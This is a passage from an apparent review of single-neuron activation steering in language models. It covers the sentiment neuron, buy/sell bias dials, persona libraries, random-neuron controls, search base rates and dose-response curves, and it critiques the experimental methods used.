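The judge should not see which condition produced each answer, because that could bias it toward finding the concept where it expects it. *SAEExplainer* (2026) adds a forced choice. Its judge reads a description of a learned feature and three sets of completions, all from bare openings such as "I think" and "We". One set comes from amplifying that feature and the other two from amplifying random features. The judge must pick the set that matches the description, so guessing succeeds a third of the time, and a judge that sees the concept everywhere gains no advantage. However, a correct pick does not measure the size of the effect.

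Judges are more reliable on some concepts than on others. In *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), human annotators agreed with a model judge on the topic of 97% of 100 texts, the sentiment of 99%, the formality of 89% and the fluency of 73%. These figures are probably too high, because the annotators saw the judge's answer and marked whether they agreed with it. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), two judges working independently gave the same verdict on only 59.2% of 7,200 comparisons between steered and unsteered answers. With one exception, they still agreed on whether the paper's correction improved each steering method. Averages over many answers are therefore more reliable than single verdicts, and an out-of-place topic, such as a volcano in a packing list, is easier to score than a change of tone.

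### The sentiment neuron of 2017

Researchers were setting single units by hand before today's chatbots existed. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) of 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network was an LSTM, an older design that reads text in order and carries its memory forward in a fixed set of numbers, here 4,096 of them, called units. The researchers then used these units to sort reviews into positive and negative. One unit with a simple threshold was nearly as accurate as all 4,096 together, classifying 92.30% of a set of film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88%.

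OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) reports fixing one unit's value at 1 or −1 while a network wrote reviews, and describes the unit as a "direct dial" for sentiment. The network praised a hammock and some trousers when the value was 1, and complained of broken products and wasted money when it was −1. Some of the negative reviews also contained positive sentences.

This experiment tested both positive and negative values of the unit, but it did not test random units for comparison or score the generated reviews. It also fixed the unit's value instead of adding to it. Product reviews already call for sentiment, since nearly all of them praise or complain, so the unit only had to influence which of the two the network wrote. The published samples are good evidence that it did.

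Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, questioned how special the unit was. They removed it from the classifier's inputs and retrained on the rest. Accuracy on the film reviews fell only from 92.28% to 91.77%, and on another dataset it rose slightly. They also trained classifiers on 1,000 random sets of 100 units, and most of these beat the sentiment neuron alone. Information about sentiment was therefore spread across many units. This doesn't conflict with the generated reviews, because Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit from the classifier's inputs, not from the network. Changing one unit can be enough to change what a network writes even if other units carry the same information.

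### A neuron for emotional distance

The most thoroughly controlled single-neuron experiment of this kind is a small one from November 2026. Chawla and Dhiman wanted to create a fictional texting partner, a "distant crush" who is guarded but sometimes warm. They tried four neurons from a public catalogue without success, so they searched for their own in Qwen3.5-4B.

They wrote two replies to each of eight messages, one guarded and one eager. Asked about meeting again soon, the guarded character might manage next week, while the eager one suggests tomorrow. They fed the written replies through the model, averaged each neuron's activation over the reply, and ranked the neurons by

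score = (‖w‖ / m) × average over the eight pairs of (guarded activation − eager activation).

‖w‖ and m are the same lengths as in the dose formula, so the score expresses the natural difference between guarded and eager replies as a dose. A score of 0.02 would mean that, on guarded replies, the neuron adds an extra vector 2% as long as the residual stream.

The results depended heavily on which texts were compared. An earlier search used pairs of guarded replies and replies in the style of an AI assistant, which differed both in how guarded they were and in who seemed to be speaking. The neurons it found either did little or made the character sound like customer support. Once both replies in each pair were in the character's own voice, the search found neuron 7515 of layer 9, or L9N7515. At a dose of 0.6, the character refused invitations coldly on every seed. At −0.6 it was effusive, and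 a random neuron at the same dose changed little. At 0.3, it turned an invitation down but proposed an alternative, which was closer to the intended behavior.

The final test used eight new social messages and one arithmetic question, with three seeds each, giving 27 replies per condition. Three language models from different vendors rated the shuffled, unlabelled replies for distance, from 1 (fully engaged) to 5 (holding back).

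| Condition | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No push | 1.17 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| Three random layer-9 neurons, dose 0.3 | 1.50–1.83 | 1.29–2.00 | 1.17–1.71 |
| L9N7515, dose 0.3 | 2.92 | 2.96 | 2.58 |
| L9N7515, dose 0.4 | 3.21 | 3.29 | 3.08 |
| Rise at dose 0.3 beyond the random neurons | 1.09–1.42 | 0.96–1.67 | 0.87–1.41 |

The last row is calculated by subtraction from the others. For rater A, amplifying L9N7515 raised the distance score by 2.92 − 1.17 = 1.75 points, while amplifying the random neurons raised it by 0.33 to 0.66. That leaves 1.09 to 1.42 points, or 62% to 81% of the rise, specific to L9N7515. Without the random neurons for comparison, all 1.75 points would have seemed specific to it.

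Amplifying random neurons probably raises the score because the unsteered character is already about as friendly as the scale allows. Its average score is 1.17, where 1 is the friendliest possible, so any disruption to the replies can only make them more distant.

The remaining gap is more convincing for rater A than for rater B, though both comparisons use only three random neurons. For rater A, the distance from L9N7515 to the nearest random neuron (1.09) is more than three times the spread among the random neurons (0.33). For rater B, it is only about 1.4 times the spread. Having three raters adds limited support because they all read the same replies, and B and C gave identical scores to 256 of 324 outputs. Their agreement makes an error in judging less likely, but it can't make up for the small number of prompts and control neurons.

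The dialogues are better evidence. An outside schedule reversed the push on the neuron between some messages, which should make the character turn cooler or warmer at those points. The final round had 24 planned switches. Raters A, B and C found that L9N7515 moved the replies in the planned direction at 21, 19 and 18 switches, and in the opposite direction at 1, 1 and 2. A random neuron on the same schedule moved them in the planned direction at 7, 9 and 8 switches, and in the opposite direction at 12, 8 and 7. General disruption might make a character seem distant, but it should not make the character turn cooler and warmer on schedule.

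The effect was nonetheless one-sided. Rater A's scores averaged 3.38 for the cool turns, 1.55 for the warm turns and 1.56 for unsteered dialogues. Reversing the steering returned the character to its usual friendliness but didn't make it any friendlier, perhaps because the scale left little room for lower scores.

The human check gave weaker evidence. A reviewer read pairs of replies, one written with L9N7515 amplified and one with a random neuron amplified, without knowing which was which. When the reviewer noticed a difference, the L9N7515 reply was more distant, but many pairs seemed about the same. The paper has usable records from only this one reviewer. Evidently, a person may not notice a difference in a given reply even when the average score on a judge's scale rises by more than a point.

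With L9N7515 at 0.3, the character also answered "what is 9 times 6" correctly in only one of three trials, compared with three of three without steering and eight of nine with the random neurons. It could still do the arithmetic, since every number it gave was right, but in some trials it replied "Who cares about math". This could be a side effect or another expression of emotional distance. It also affects the ratings above. If two dodged answers went from a score of 1 to a score of 5, they alone would add 8/27, or about 0.3, to the average.

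Without the character prompt, on six ordinary assistant tasks, the same dose lowered warmth only from 3.28 to 3.06, while a random neuron left it at 3.28. So L9N7515 makes a character who is chatting with a friend more distant, but does little to make Qwen3.5-4B distant in general. Whether the neuron is sufficient therefore depends partly on the character prompt.

The authors describe their selection as exploratory. They tried several contrasts, candidates, doses and prompts before the final round. Testing on fresh messages helps rule out a neuron that happened to suit the eight original pairs, but it protects less well against a long search in which the experimenters could keep adjusting the set-up until something worked. Another group could resolve most of this doubt with little effort by repeating the experiment with the neuron, dose and prompt fixed in advance and more random neurons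 for comparison.

### A dial between buying and selling

Park and colleagues had an outcome that needs no judge. They gave a model equal amounts of good and bad news about a company and asked it to choose "buy" or "sell", for 427 stock-market tickers, with the evidence in random order and the two options in alternating order. Their measure of bias is

π = (buys − sells) / (buys + sells),

which runs from −1 (always sell) to 1 (always buy). Since the evidence is balanced, a model without a leaning should score near 0. Qwen3-8B scored 0.575, which means that it chose to buy about 79% of the time.

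To find a neuron that could correct this, they calculated how strongly a small change in each neuron's activation would shift the model's preference for "buy" over "sell", and kept the most sensitive neurons as candidates. They split the tickers into two groups, measured π at a range of constants on one group, and worked out which constant should give each target value. They then applied those constants unchanged to the other group, recorded how far π was from the targets, and chose the neuron with the smallest error as the dial.

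In all five models tested, each from a different company, π rose or fell steadily as the constant increased. Adjusting one neuron moved four of the models across nearly the whole range from always selling to always buying, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B covered less of it. For Qwen3-8B, the best neuron was number 4099 in layer 23, with an error of 0.038, or about two percentage points in the share of "buy" decisions. The setting meant to remove the bias lowered π from 0.575 to −0.010.

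The division into two groups is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. The authors used the second group to pick the winner, so the winner's error on that group makes it look slightly better than it is. They then recalculated the final settings on all 427 tickers. The −0.010 therefore measures how well they could tune the settings, not how well those settings would work on new companies. This does not threaten the main effect, because luck in selection could not move a model from nearly always selling to nearly always buying.

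A more serious gap is the lack of random neurons. For a small constant c, the change in the model's preference is approximately

c × (sensitivity of the preference to the neuron's activation),

so any neuron with a sensitivity other than zero will shift the preference steadily in one direction, at least at first. Balanced evidence also leaves many decisions close to the tipping point, where a slight shift is enough to reverse them. A smooth curve is thus roughly what one would expect from a good many neurons, and the experiment doesn't tell us how many.

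More than one neuron in Qwen3-8B can move the decision on its own in this setting. The paper lists the five best candidates: two neurons in layer 23, two in layer 25 and one in layer 26. The first four cover the full range, with errors of 0.038, 0.048, 0.054 and 0.079, and the fifth covers most of it. Without neuron 4099, the dial would have been neuron 9117 of layer 25, whose error is only 0.010 larger. None of these neurons can therefore be the only place where Qwen3-8B keeps its attitude to shares.

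Amplifying such a neuron may also change the model's judgment or only make a particular word more likely. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors from multiple-choice questions in which A stood for "taboo", B for "normal" and C for "expected". They then applied the same vectors after reassigning the letters so that A stood for "expected", B for "taboo" and C for "normal". The vectors still favoured the old letters, with an effect of 3.00, while their effect on the intended meanings was slightly negative, at −0.33. On another dataset, about the morality of actions, the effect on the meanings was stronger. A shift in multiple-choice answers can therefore come from favouring either a letter or a meaning.

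Park and colleagues varied the order of "buy" and "sell", which rules out a preference for the first option, but they never changed what the words meant. The model's stated reasons changed with its decisions. However, the required format puts the decision before the reason, and a model that has just written "sell" will naturally go on to justify selling.

The experiment with a research agent is more informative because the model has to look for information before it decides. Qwen3-8B received only a company's name, ticker and reporting period, and wrote search queries about its latest earnings call. With the dial at a more negative setting (−34.42, compared with −11.44 in the main test), the share of queries for bad news rose by 88% relative to the unmodified model. A preference for the word "sell" would hardly explain that increase, though a general preference for gloomy words might.

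The dial did not simply make the model ignore the evidence either. The authors varied the mix from entirely bad news to entirely good news and fitted the results with the curve

π = tanh(k(x − δ)),

where x is the balance of the evidence, k is how steeply the model responds to it, and δ is the balance at which the model is undecided. In Qwen3-8B, the dial moved δ from −0.346 to 0.019 and left k nearly the same, at 1.978 compared with 1.806. Before the change, the news had to be distinctly bad before the model was in two minds. Afterwards, it was undecided when the news was mixed, and it still responded to good and bad news as sharply as before. On seven standard benchmarks, the largest drop for any of the five models was 1.60 percentage points, so a general breakdown is not a plausible explanation.

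### Concept units in a specially trained model

Neither experiment makes a model bring up a topic unprompted. Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) come closer in *TopK Language Models*, but they use an unusual kind of model. They trained models of up to about a billion parameters in which most layers keep only the 64 largest entries of their output vector and set the rest to zero. They wanted single entries to be easy to interpret without training a sparse autoencoder afterwards.

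The amplified units are entries of this output vector and would be coordinates of the residual stream in an ordinary model. Unlike neurons in the middle of an MLP block, they have no write vector of the usual kind. Unit 894, for instance, came to respond to the word "work" in nearly all the layers, because the same coordinate runs through the whole model, whereas an MLP neuron belongs to one layer.

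The authors looked for units that respond to a narrow group of related words, read the words that activated each unit most, and gave it a label by hand. They then added a constant to one unit at every position while the model continued the phrase "Once upon a time". Constants between 5 and 30 had the clearest effects. With no push, the model began a story about two brothers. The paper prints one continuation for each of four amplified units:

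| Label | Unit (layer:entry) | What the model wrote about |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 22:894 | a huge power plant, and engines driven by other engines |
| Number | 19:1439 | hardly anything but number words |
| History | 18:44 | Romans and Greeks calling people "primitive" |
| Science | 17:218 | scientists, and a young man from Kiev who visits them |

The caption also names a unit for "energy", 21:1957, but the paper prints no text from it. The "work" text would fit the label "energy" at least as well. Work and energy are closely related in physics, and the model learned from educational web pages, so the "work" unit may have more to do with machines than with jobs. A reader who knows the label will find work in the passage, but a judge who hasn't seen it might not.

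The only control is a single unsteered continuation. The experiment has no reversed push, random unit or scoring, and one sample per unit can't show how often the effect occurs. These gaps matter more for some rows than others. Ordinary stories don't open with a string of "fourteen", "five" and "seven", so the "number" unit almost certainly caused that text, although the result is barely language and would score zero for fluency. The "science" continuation is coherent and on topic, but a model trained on educational pages might occasionally put scientists into a fairy tale without steering. A forced-choice test like the one in *SAEExplainer* would have been easy to add. A judge would see the continuations without labels, mixed with some from random units, and try to match them up.

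### A topic, a style and a decision

The experiments test different kinds of change, and they leave different controls out.

| | Radford and colleagues | Chawla and Dhiman | Park and colleagues | Takahashi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of change | attitude of a review | style of a character | choice between two words | topic of a story |
| Operation | fix at 1 or −1 | add a constant | add a constant | add a constant |
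| Unsteered comparison | none shown | yes | yes | one sample |
| Both signs | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Random units | none | three | none | none |
| Scoring | none | three blind model judges, one human reviewer | count of decisions | none |

Introducing a topic takes the largest change in the model's predictions. Raising a word's chance of coming next from one in a million to 50% means raising its log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) by about 13.8, while raising one of two options from 25% to 75% takes only 2.2. A long answer makes introducing a topic easier because the word can appear anywhere in it. A 1% chance at each of 200 tokens gives an 87% chance of at least one appearance. But going from one in a million to 1% still takes an increase of about 9.2, four times as much as the switch between options.

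A topic that appears in responses to benign prompts is the strongest sign that a neuron's write vector carries the concept, because the unsteered model almost never produces the topic, random pushes seldom produce it, and judges recognise it easily. However, a neuron may only insert a word into the text. When Chawla and Dhiman tried the catalogue neuron "Partner", their character said words like "partner" without behaving like one. Similarly, a neuron that puts "lava" between "socks" and "sunscreen" in a packing list only promotes a word, whereas one that makes the list recommend sturdy boots for the crater rim has changed what the list is about.

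A change of style is harder to attribute to one neuron, because many kinds of disturbance will alter the warmth of a reply. Comparison with random neurons is therefore essential. In Chawla and Dhiman's results, randomly chosen neurons produced between a fifth and two fifths of the apparent effect for rater A.

Changing a model's decision between two options is the easiest effect to measure, but it is the weakest evidence about where a concept is located, because many neurons may be able to change the decision. Park and colleagues wanted a reliable way to control the decision, so for their purpose it doesn't matter if five neurons in one model can do it. But it matters a great deal for the claim that a particular neuron is responsible for a concept. None of these experiments tried more than three random neurons from a single layer, which is too few to estimate how often a randomly chosen neuron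 would work just as well.

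## Pushing every neuron: base rates and replications

Estimating how often an arbitrary neuron changes an answer requires pushing many neurons. For the *Neuron Persona Library* in October 2026, Joshua Fonseca Rivera pushed each of the 442,368 MLP neurons of Qwen3-8B alone, up and then down, and asked the model "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 final replies, or 3.9%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. For example, it answered that it was a smallpox virus when neuron 271 of layer 7 was pushed up.

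### How the library tests a neuron

The library scales each push with the usual dose formula, but the dose is named "strength". At a strength of 1.0, the added vector is as long as the residual stream typically is on this prompt. Fonseca Rivera used strengths of 1.25, 1.0, 0.75 and 0.5. Even the weakest is well above the dose of 0.3 that Chawla and Dhiman used in most of their tests.

The procedure first pushes each neuron at a strength of 1.25. If the reply is incoherent, it tries 1.0, then 0.75, then 0.5, and keeps the coherent reply from the strongest push. The model always picks its most probable next token (greedy decoding) and writes at most 160 tokens per reply. The project generated 1,891,603 replies, of which just over a million were retries. Since each push can have at most three retries, at least 38% of the first attempts must have produced incoherent replies.

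This rule gives each neuron a good chance to show a strong effect, but it makes neurons hard to compare because one reply may come from a push 2.5 times as strong as another. It can also hide effects. If a neuron produced a talking volcano at 0.75 and a coherent but ordinary answer at 1.25, the library would contain only the ordinary answer.

The judge, Claude Haiku 5.5, reads each reply alongside the model's normal answer. It assigns a category, a persona name, a description and some tags, and scores weirdness and coherence from 0 to 10. No human has checked its labels. Even a small error rate matters because personas are uncommon. If the judge mislabelled 1% of the roughly 850,000 other replies as personas, it would add about 8,500 false ones, a quarter of the reported total. The real error rate may well be lower, since a claim to be a virus is easy to recognise, but an assistant with a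 new name or an odd manner is harder to classify.

### How often a push does something odd

Some neurons may have produced a persona when pushed in each direction, so the 34,220 persona replies came from between 17,110 and 34,220 neurons, or about 4% to 8% of the model's neurons. The model went off topic in another 35,074 replies. For this model and question, about one push in thirteen led to a persona or an off-topic reply.

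An experimenter with only a few control neurons could easily miss effects this common. If each random push has a 3.9% chance of producing a persona, the chance that three of them produce none is 0.961³, or about 89%. The experimenter would then probably conclude that pushing random neurons doesn't produce personas. It takes 76 random pushes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

*Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) uses several controls sensibly. The researchers pushed a chosen group of neurons to make an audio model, DeSTA2.5-Audio, answer "happy", then pushed five random groups of the same size. They compared the chosen group with the spread of the random groups' results instead of the average, because an average hides the occasional random group that works. But with only five random groups, the chosen group would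 still rank first by chance one time in six.

The library's base rate covers only neurons, so it can't show whether write vectors, which training has shaped, produce more personas than arbitrary vectors of the same length. *neuron explorer* (2026) makes a similar comparison in Qwen3.5-4B. The tool pushes all 9,216 neurons of a layer up and down, keeps the generated text, and ranks the neurons against pushes in random directions. According to its author's research log, 1,803 neurons in layer 22 (19.6%) and 757 in layer 8 (8.2%) scored higher than every random direction.

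The more random directions each neuron is compared with, the more surprising these shares are. If neurons were no different from random directions, about a fifth would beat four controls, but only 1% would beat 99. Whatever the number of controls, a neuron that beats them all is not unusual when 1,802 others in the same layer do too. A researcher who has found one such neuron can reasonably say that pushing it has more effect than pushing in a random direction, but needs other evidence to say that the neuron is specially connected to a particular concept.

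### Running the same push again

Repeating the same push often gives a different reply, even with greedy decoding, which involves no random sampling. A graphics processor usually handles several prompts together in a batch, and changing the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. Because it rounds as it goes, the sums then differ slightly. This usually doesn't affect the reply, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the reply depends on that choice.

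Fonseca Rivera reports that, under strong pushes, about a third of replies change when only the batch changes. A careful comparison between a pushed and an unpushed model therefore needs the same prompt, seed and batch layout. Otherwise, rounding may cause part of the difference between their replies.

The personas are more stable than the replies in general. Fonseca Rivera reran 580 clear personas in three batch layouts, and 536 (92%) reproduced. The rate for the whole library is probably lower, because these were clear cases. Even at 92%, about 2,600 of the 34,220 personas would fail to reappear.

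A successful rerun makes it unlikely that rounding caused the model to mention the smallpox virus. But the rerun uses the same prompt, so it can't show whether the neuron would make the model mention smallpox when answering about other topics.

### What one striking reply is worth

When asked for its identity, the unmodified Qwen3-8B gives its name and maker, so if the smallpox reply appears again on a rerun, the push caused it. But the neuron may have little to do with smallpox. A strong push could stop the model from giving its usual identity, and because it still has to answer the question, it gives another. Which one it gives might depend on details of this prompt and this push that wouldn't matter elsewhere.

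The way someone found the neuron determines how seriously to take this possibility. Suppose that pushing neurons unrelated to volcanoes still makes the model mention volcanoes now and then. The expected number of accidental mentions is the rate of such accidents multiplied by the number of pushes, which gives the following figures for a search as large as the library:

| Rate of accidental mentions | Expected number in 884,736 replies | Chance of at least one in the library | Chance for one neuron chosen beforehand, pushed both ways |
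|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 88 | nearly 100% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8.8 | 99.99% | 1 in 50,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.88 | 59% | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.09 | 8% | 1 in 5 million |

Even if pushing a neuron had only a one-in-a-million chance of making the model mention a volcano by accident, a search through the replies from every neuron would be more likely than not to find at least one accidental mention. An accidental mention from a single neuron chosen beforehand would be extremely unlikely.

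Browsing without a concept in mind makes the problem worse. A visitor didn't have to predict smallpox and would have been just as struck by cholera or a lighthouse. With 34,220 personas to choose from, something striking was bound to turn up.

A commenter on *do we need sparsity afterall*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, makes a similar objection to a different kind of search. The post ranked neurons by gradient, which measures how sensitive the model's output is to each neuron, and reported that a small subset had a disproportionate influence on the next token. The commenter replied that you would expect such a subset even if the neurons were random, especially after sorting them by gradient. The objection also applies to the neurons that switched models between "buy" and "sell", since Park and colleagues began with the most sensitive ones.

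A neuron found by searching outputs may still cause the concept, but it needs a new test. Before generating any text, the experimenter should write down the prompts, the strength of the push, the words that will count as a success and the number of successes required. For the smallpox neuron, the prediction might be that at least three of ten answers to benign prompts will mention an infectious disease.

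Suppose that pushes on other neurons bring up infectious disease in one answer in 1,000. The chance of three or more mentions in ten answers is then about

120 × (1/1,000)³ = 0.00000012,

where 120 is the number of ways to choose three prompts from ten. Even if someone put all 34,220 personas through tests this strict, the expected number of accidental passes would be only 0.004. A modest test on fresh prompts can therefore make up for an enormous search.

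The calculation assumes that an accident on one prompt doesn't make an accident on the next more likely. Ten rewordings of "Who are you?" would badly violate that assumption. They also wouldn't show whether the neuron promotes smallpox in general or only disturbs the model's identity, because a neuron that replaces the model's identity could make it give the same strange answer to all ten. Asking the model for a packing list is a better test. If the neuron's write vector promotes smallpox in general, the list might include a vaccination certificate, but there is no reason to expect one if the neuron only disturbs the model's identity.

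Writing down the words beforehand matters because a vivid reply fits many labels. "I am a smallpox virus" could suggest a neuron for smallpox, disease, microscopic things or villains. If the packing list included soap, someone who had not settled on a label could count that as a success for the label "hygiene".

### Choosing the neuron first

An experimenter can avoid most of this by choosing the neuron and the concept before seeing any outputs, as Shone and Dunlap did when they picked neurons by their labels and weights before steering with them. A neuron then cannot be selected because of a lucky reply. If an experimenter chooses a neuron for its volcano passages, and steering with it puts lava into a packing list on the first attempt, the result needs no correction for a search through 884,736 replies.

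Researchers may still search a smaller set of neurons. Chawla and Dhiman, for example, tried several candidates before settling on L9N7515. Trying ten candidates makes an accidental success up to ten times as likely. The number of candidates tried is worth reporting, though it requires a much smaller correction than a search of the whole model does.

One advantage of searching by output is that it can find neurons that labels miss. The page for *neuron explorer* gives an example from Cammarata. Automated interpretation based on top-activating passages had labeled one neuron as polysemantic for commas. The neuron actually tracked Colorado-related contexts, and pushing it made the model write hiking plans. A search for a Colorado neuron by label would have missed it, much as it would have missed the neuron for "John".

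The evidence for the Colorado neuron is also more convincing than a reply alone, because what is known about the neuron's inputs fits what pushing it produced. One could check the smallpox neuron the same way, by looking at the texts on which it is active. The person reading those texts should not know about the reply, since a reader looking for a link to disease will often find one in twenty miscellaneous passages.

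### Prompts that show an effect

"Who are you?" is an efficient question for a large survey because the normal answer hardly varies and any change of identity is visible in the first sentence. It works less well on a model with no settled identity, as Breen found in *Talkie Persona Library* with Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931. Talkie normally answers as a historical person or a member of some profession, so counting personas does not measure the effect of a push.

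Breen began with 400 random neurons, ten from each of 40 layers, and then turned to the layers that looked promising. A larger search covered another 5,984 single-neuron pushes and 1,668 trials that pushed two neurons together. From these, OpenAI's coding agent Codex picked 42 "discoveries" for being surprising, specific and readable. That is about one trial in 180, so the discoveries can't show what a typical neuron does. Breen describes a surprising reply as a lead for follow-up and warns that the later samples do not establish population rates. The selected candidates were also tested on two alternative prompts, which is a start on the testing needed for neurons found by searching.

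In another demonstration, the experimenter selected the prompts as well. Benson's *These neurons control territorial claims* presents 14 neurons of Qwen3.5-4B on a world map, where flags and symbols show which country the model assigns a region to, or whether it calls the region disputed. Pushing a neuron changes some of the answers. Below the map is a set of "revealing prompts", described as "Chosen to make the neuron's influence visible."

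That is a reasonable way to build a demonstration, and the changed answers are real effects of the pushes. But it omits the prompts on which pushing had little effect, so a reader can't tell whether a neuron affects most questions about territory or only a few. The prompts are also direct questions about ownership, so, as with "buy" and "sell", a push may only need to shift the model from one already plausible answer to another. Justifying the word "control" in the title would require a much broader test, with regions and wording chosen in advance and random neurons pushed on the same questions.

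### Recipes in other hands

Catalogues of single neurons make it easy for others to try the same pushes. Before searching for their own neuron, Chawla and Dhiman tried four from a catalogue called Neuronary.

| Recipe | Neuron | Result in the character's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Partner | L21N9052 | words such as "partner", without the intended manner |
| Sleepy | L19N4699 | content about sleep |
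| Second Guesser | L11N1807 | echoed the prompt or dropped the role |
| Secret obsession | L19N5580 | repetitive, incoherent text |

None of the four neurons did what the authors wanted, but the results are more mixed as a test of the catalogue's labels. "Partner" and "Sleepy" both brought their concepts into conversations that weren't designed to include them. The "Sleepy" result is similar to the volcano in the packing list, although the paper gives no count of how often it happened. When the authors combined L9N7515 with a fifth catalogue neuron, L13N4810, which is labelled for affection, the character became cute instead of guarded at every dose they tried.

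The other two recipes are harder to judge. Chawla and Dhiman report results at only one push strength, which may differ from the one used in the catalogue. "Secret obsession" produced incoherent text, possibly because the label is wrong or because the push was too strong for this set-up.

Three broader audits appeared in late October 2026: N. Watson's *Persona neurons, pushed hard* and *What steering demos measure*, and Martin Bowling's *I audited the viral Qwen neuron zoo*. Chawla and Dhiman summarise them as showing that many published recipes are fragile or nonspecific. The effects varied with the dose, the evaluation context and quantization (storing a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory). Chawla and Dhiman also cite *What steering demos measure* for the observation that a push's effect need not follow a single descriptive label.

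A fragile effect may be real under the original conditions but disappear when someone changes the prompt or the precision. Repeating the recipe on new prompts can reveal this. A nonspecific effect may reappear every time, but pushing other neurons produces it too, so the catalogue entry names the wrong cause. Detecting this requires pushing random neurons for comparison. Replicators also need to try more than one dose, because a recipe that fails at 0.5 might work at 0.3.

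## How the effect changes with the size of the push

A test at a single dose can miss a neuron's effect because the dose is too weak or too strong. For example, pushing a volcano neuron might leave a packing list unchanged at a dose of 0.3 and turn it into gibberish at 1.5, but make the model recommend heatproof boots at 0.8. To check for this, the experimenter can repeat the test at a range of positive and negative doses and plot how often the concept appears and how often the text stays coherent. Pharmacologists call this kind of plot a dose-response curve.

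The curve shows where the effect begins (onset), whether a positive or negative push produces it, where pushing harder stops increasing it (saturation), and where the text breaks down (collapse). An effect that begins well below collapse is more convincing than one that appears just before it, when the push is already damaging the text. The random neurons need to be tested over the same range of push sizes as the chosen neuron, because a random neuron that does nothing at 0.3 might have its onset at 0.5.

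*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) shows the usual pattern for steering vectors. As the strength increased, the share of successful answers rose and then fell, because under-steered answers became steadily less common and over-steered answers steadily more common. The useful range of strengths varied widely. With one method, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct needed less than a twentieth of the strength that two other models needed.

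### Why a word's probability can rise and then fall

Part of this shape follows from how a model turns scores into probabilities. Suppose that a push of size c raises the score of each token t by c × k, where k is the token's logit-lens value for the write vector. The log-probability of a token then changes at the rate

k of that token − average k over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities.

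As the push grows, a token becomes more likely as long as its k is above the average. A larger push also moves more probability toward tokens with a high k, which raises the average. Eventually the average exceeds the k of every token except the one with the highest k.

For example, suppose the scores of "tent", "volcano" and "lava" start at 10, 5 and 0. Each unit of push adds 2 to the score of "volcano" and 3 to the score of "lava", and leaves the score of "tent" unchanged.

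| Push | "tent" | "volcano" | "lava" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.01% |
| 3.5 | 10.0% | 73.6% | 16.4% |
| 8 | under 0.01% | 4.7% | 95.3% |

Someone who tested only a push of 8 would conclude that the neuron promotes "lava" and has little to do with "volcano". If the token with the highest k were a word fragment, the same push would fill the answer with that fragment.

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved that most tokens follow this single-peak pattern in a simplified model, and they also found it in real language models. Their proof assumes that each token belongs to exactly one concept, which is not true of real vocabularies. In their model, tokens outside the target concept peak at a lower strength than tokens inside it, so over some range of strengths the target words are still becoming more likely while the others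 are becoming less likely. Where the peak falls also depends on the prompt, so the best strength for a packing list may not be the best one for an email about a late parcel.

### The control window

Liu set out to explain why pushing one neuron redirects a model's answer while pushing another only wrecks it. The account begins with a quantity called the coherence budget:

B = length of the residual stream / length of the write vector.

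B is the constant at which the added vector is as long as the residual stream. In the earlier example, B is 100/0.5 = 200. The dose x, as defined before, is the constant divided by B.

Later layers respond mainly to the direction of the residual stream, so the next step is to measure how far a push turns it. Liu describes that direction by its alignment with the write vector, which is the cosine of the angle between them. An alignment of 0 means they are perpendicular, and 1 means they point the same way.

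Let the residual stream have length R and start out perpendicular to the write vector. The push adds a vector of length xR at a right angle to it. By Pythagoras, the new stream has length

√(R² + x²R²) = R√(1 + x²).

Its component along the write vector is xR, so

alignment = xR / (R√(1 + x²)) = x / √(1 + x²).

The formula x/√(1 + x²) gives 0.29 at x = 0.3 and 0.78 at x = 1.25. When a later layer normalises the sum, it shrinks the original stream to 1/√(1 + x²) of its size, as the last column shows.

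| Dose x | Alignment | Original stream left after normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.96 |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| 1.25 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 1.5 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.32 |

The effect saturates because the curve flattens at high doses. Doubling the dose from 0.3 to 0.6 raises the alignment by 0.22, while doubling it from 1.5 to 3 raises it by only 0.12. At high doses, the input to the next layers is mostly the write vector, which is the same for every prompt. This may be why the text collapses.

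Liu measured the alignment in six models and found that it matched the formula to two decimal places. If the starting alignment a is not zero, the formula becomes (a + x)/√(1 + 2ax + x²). A starting alignment of 0.2 becomes 0.45 at a dose of 0.3 and −0.10 at a dose of −0.3, so equal pushes in opposite directions are not equivalent tests.

The length of the stream may also have some effect. A push with x = 1.25 makes the stream 1.6 times as long, so whatever later layers add to it counts for less. *A geometric account of activation steering through angle*, a post on LessWrong, proposes a way to vary angle and length separately, and points out that earlier work on steering by pure rotation had assumed the length had to stay fixed without testing this sufficiently.

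The account also includes two thresholds. The trigger is the alignment at which the new behaviour appears, and the collapse ceiling is the alignment at which the text becomes incoherent. A neuron can control the behaviour while keeping the text coherent only if its trigger is lower than its ceiling. The range between them is the control window.

Liu acknowledges that this rule is close to a definition, because "coherent control" just means that the behaviour changes before the text becomes incoherent. The rule becomes a scientific claim only if someone can predict the two thresholds before pushing the neuron.

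### Tests on collapse, language and arithmetic

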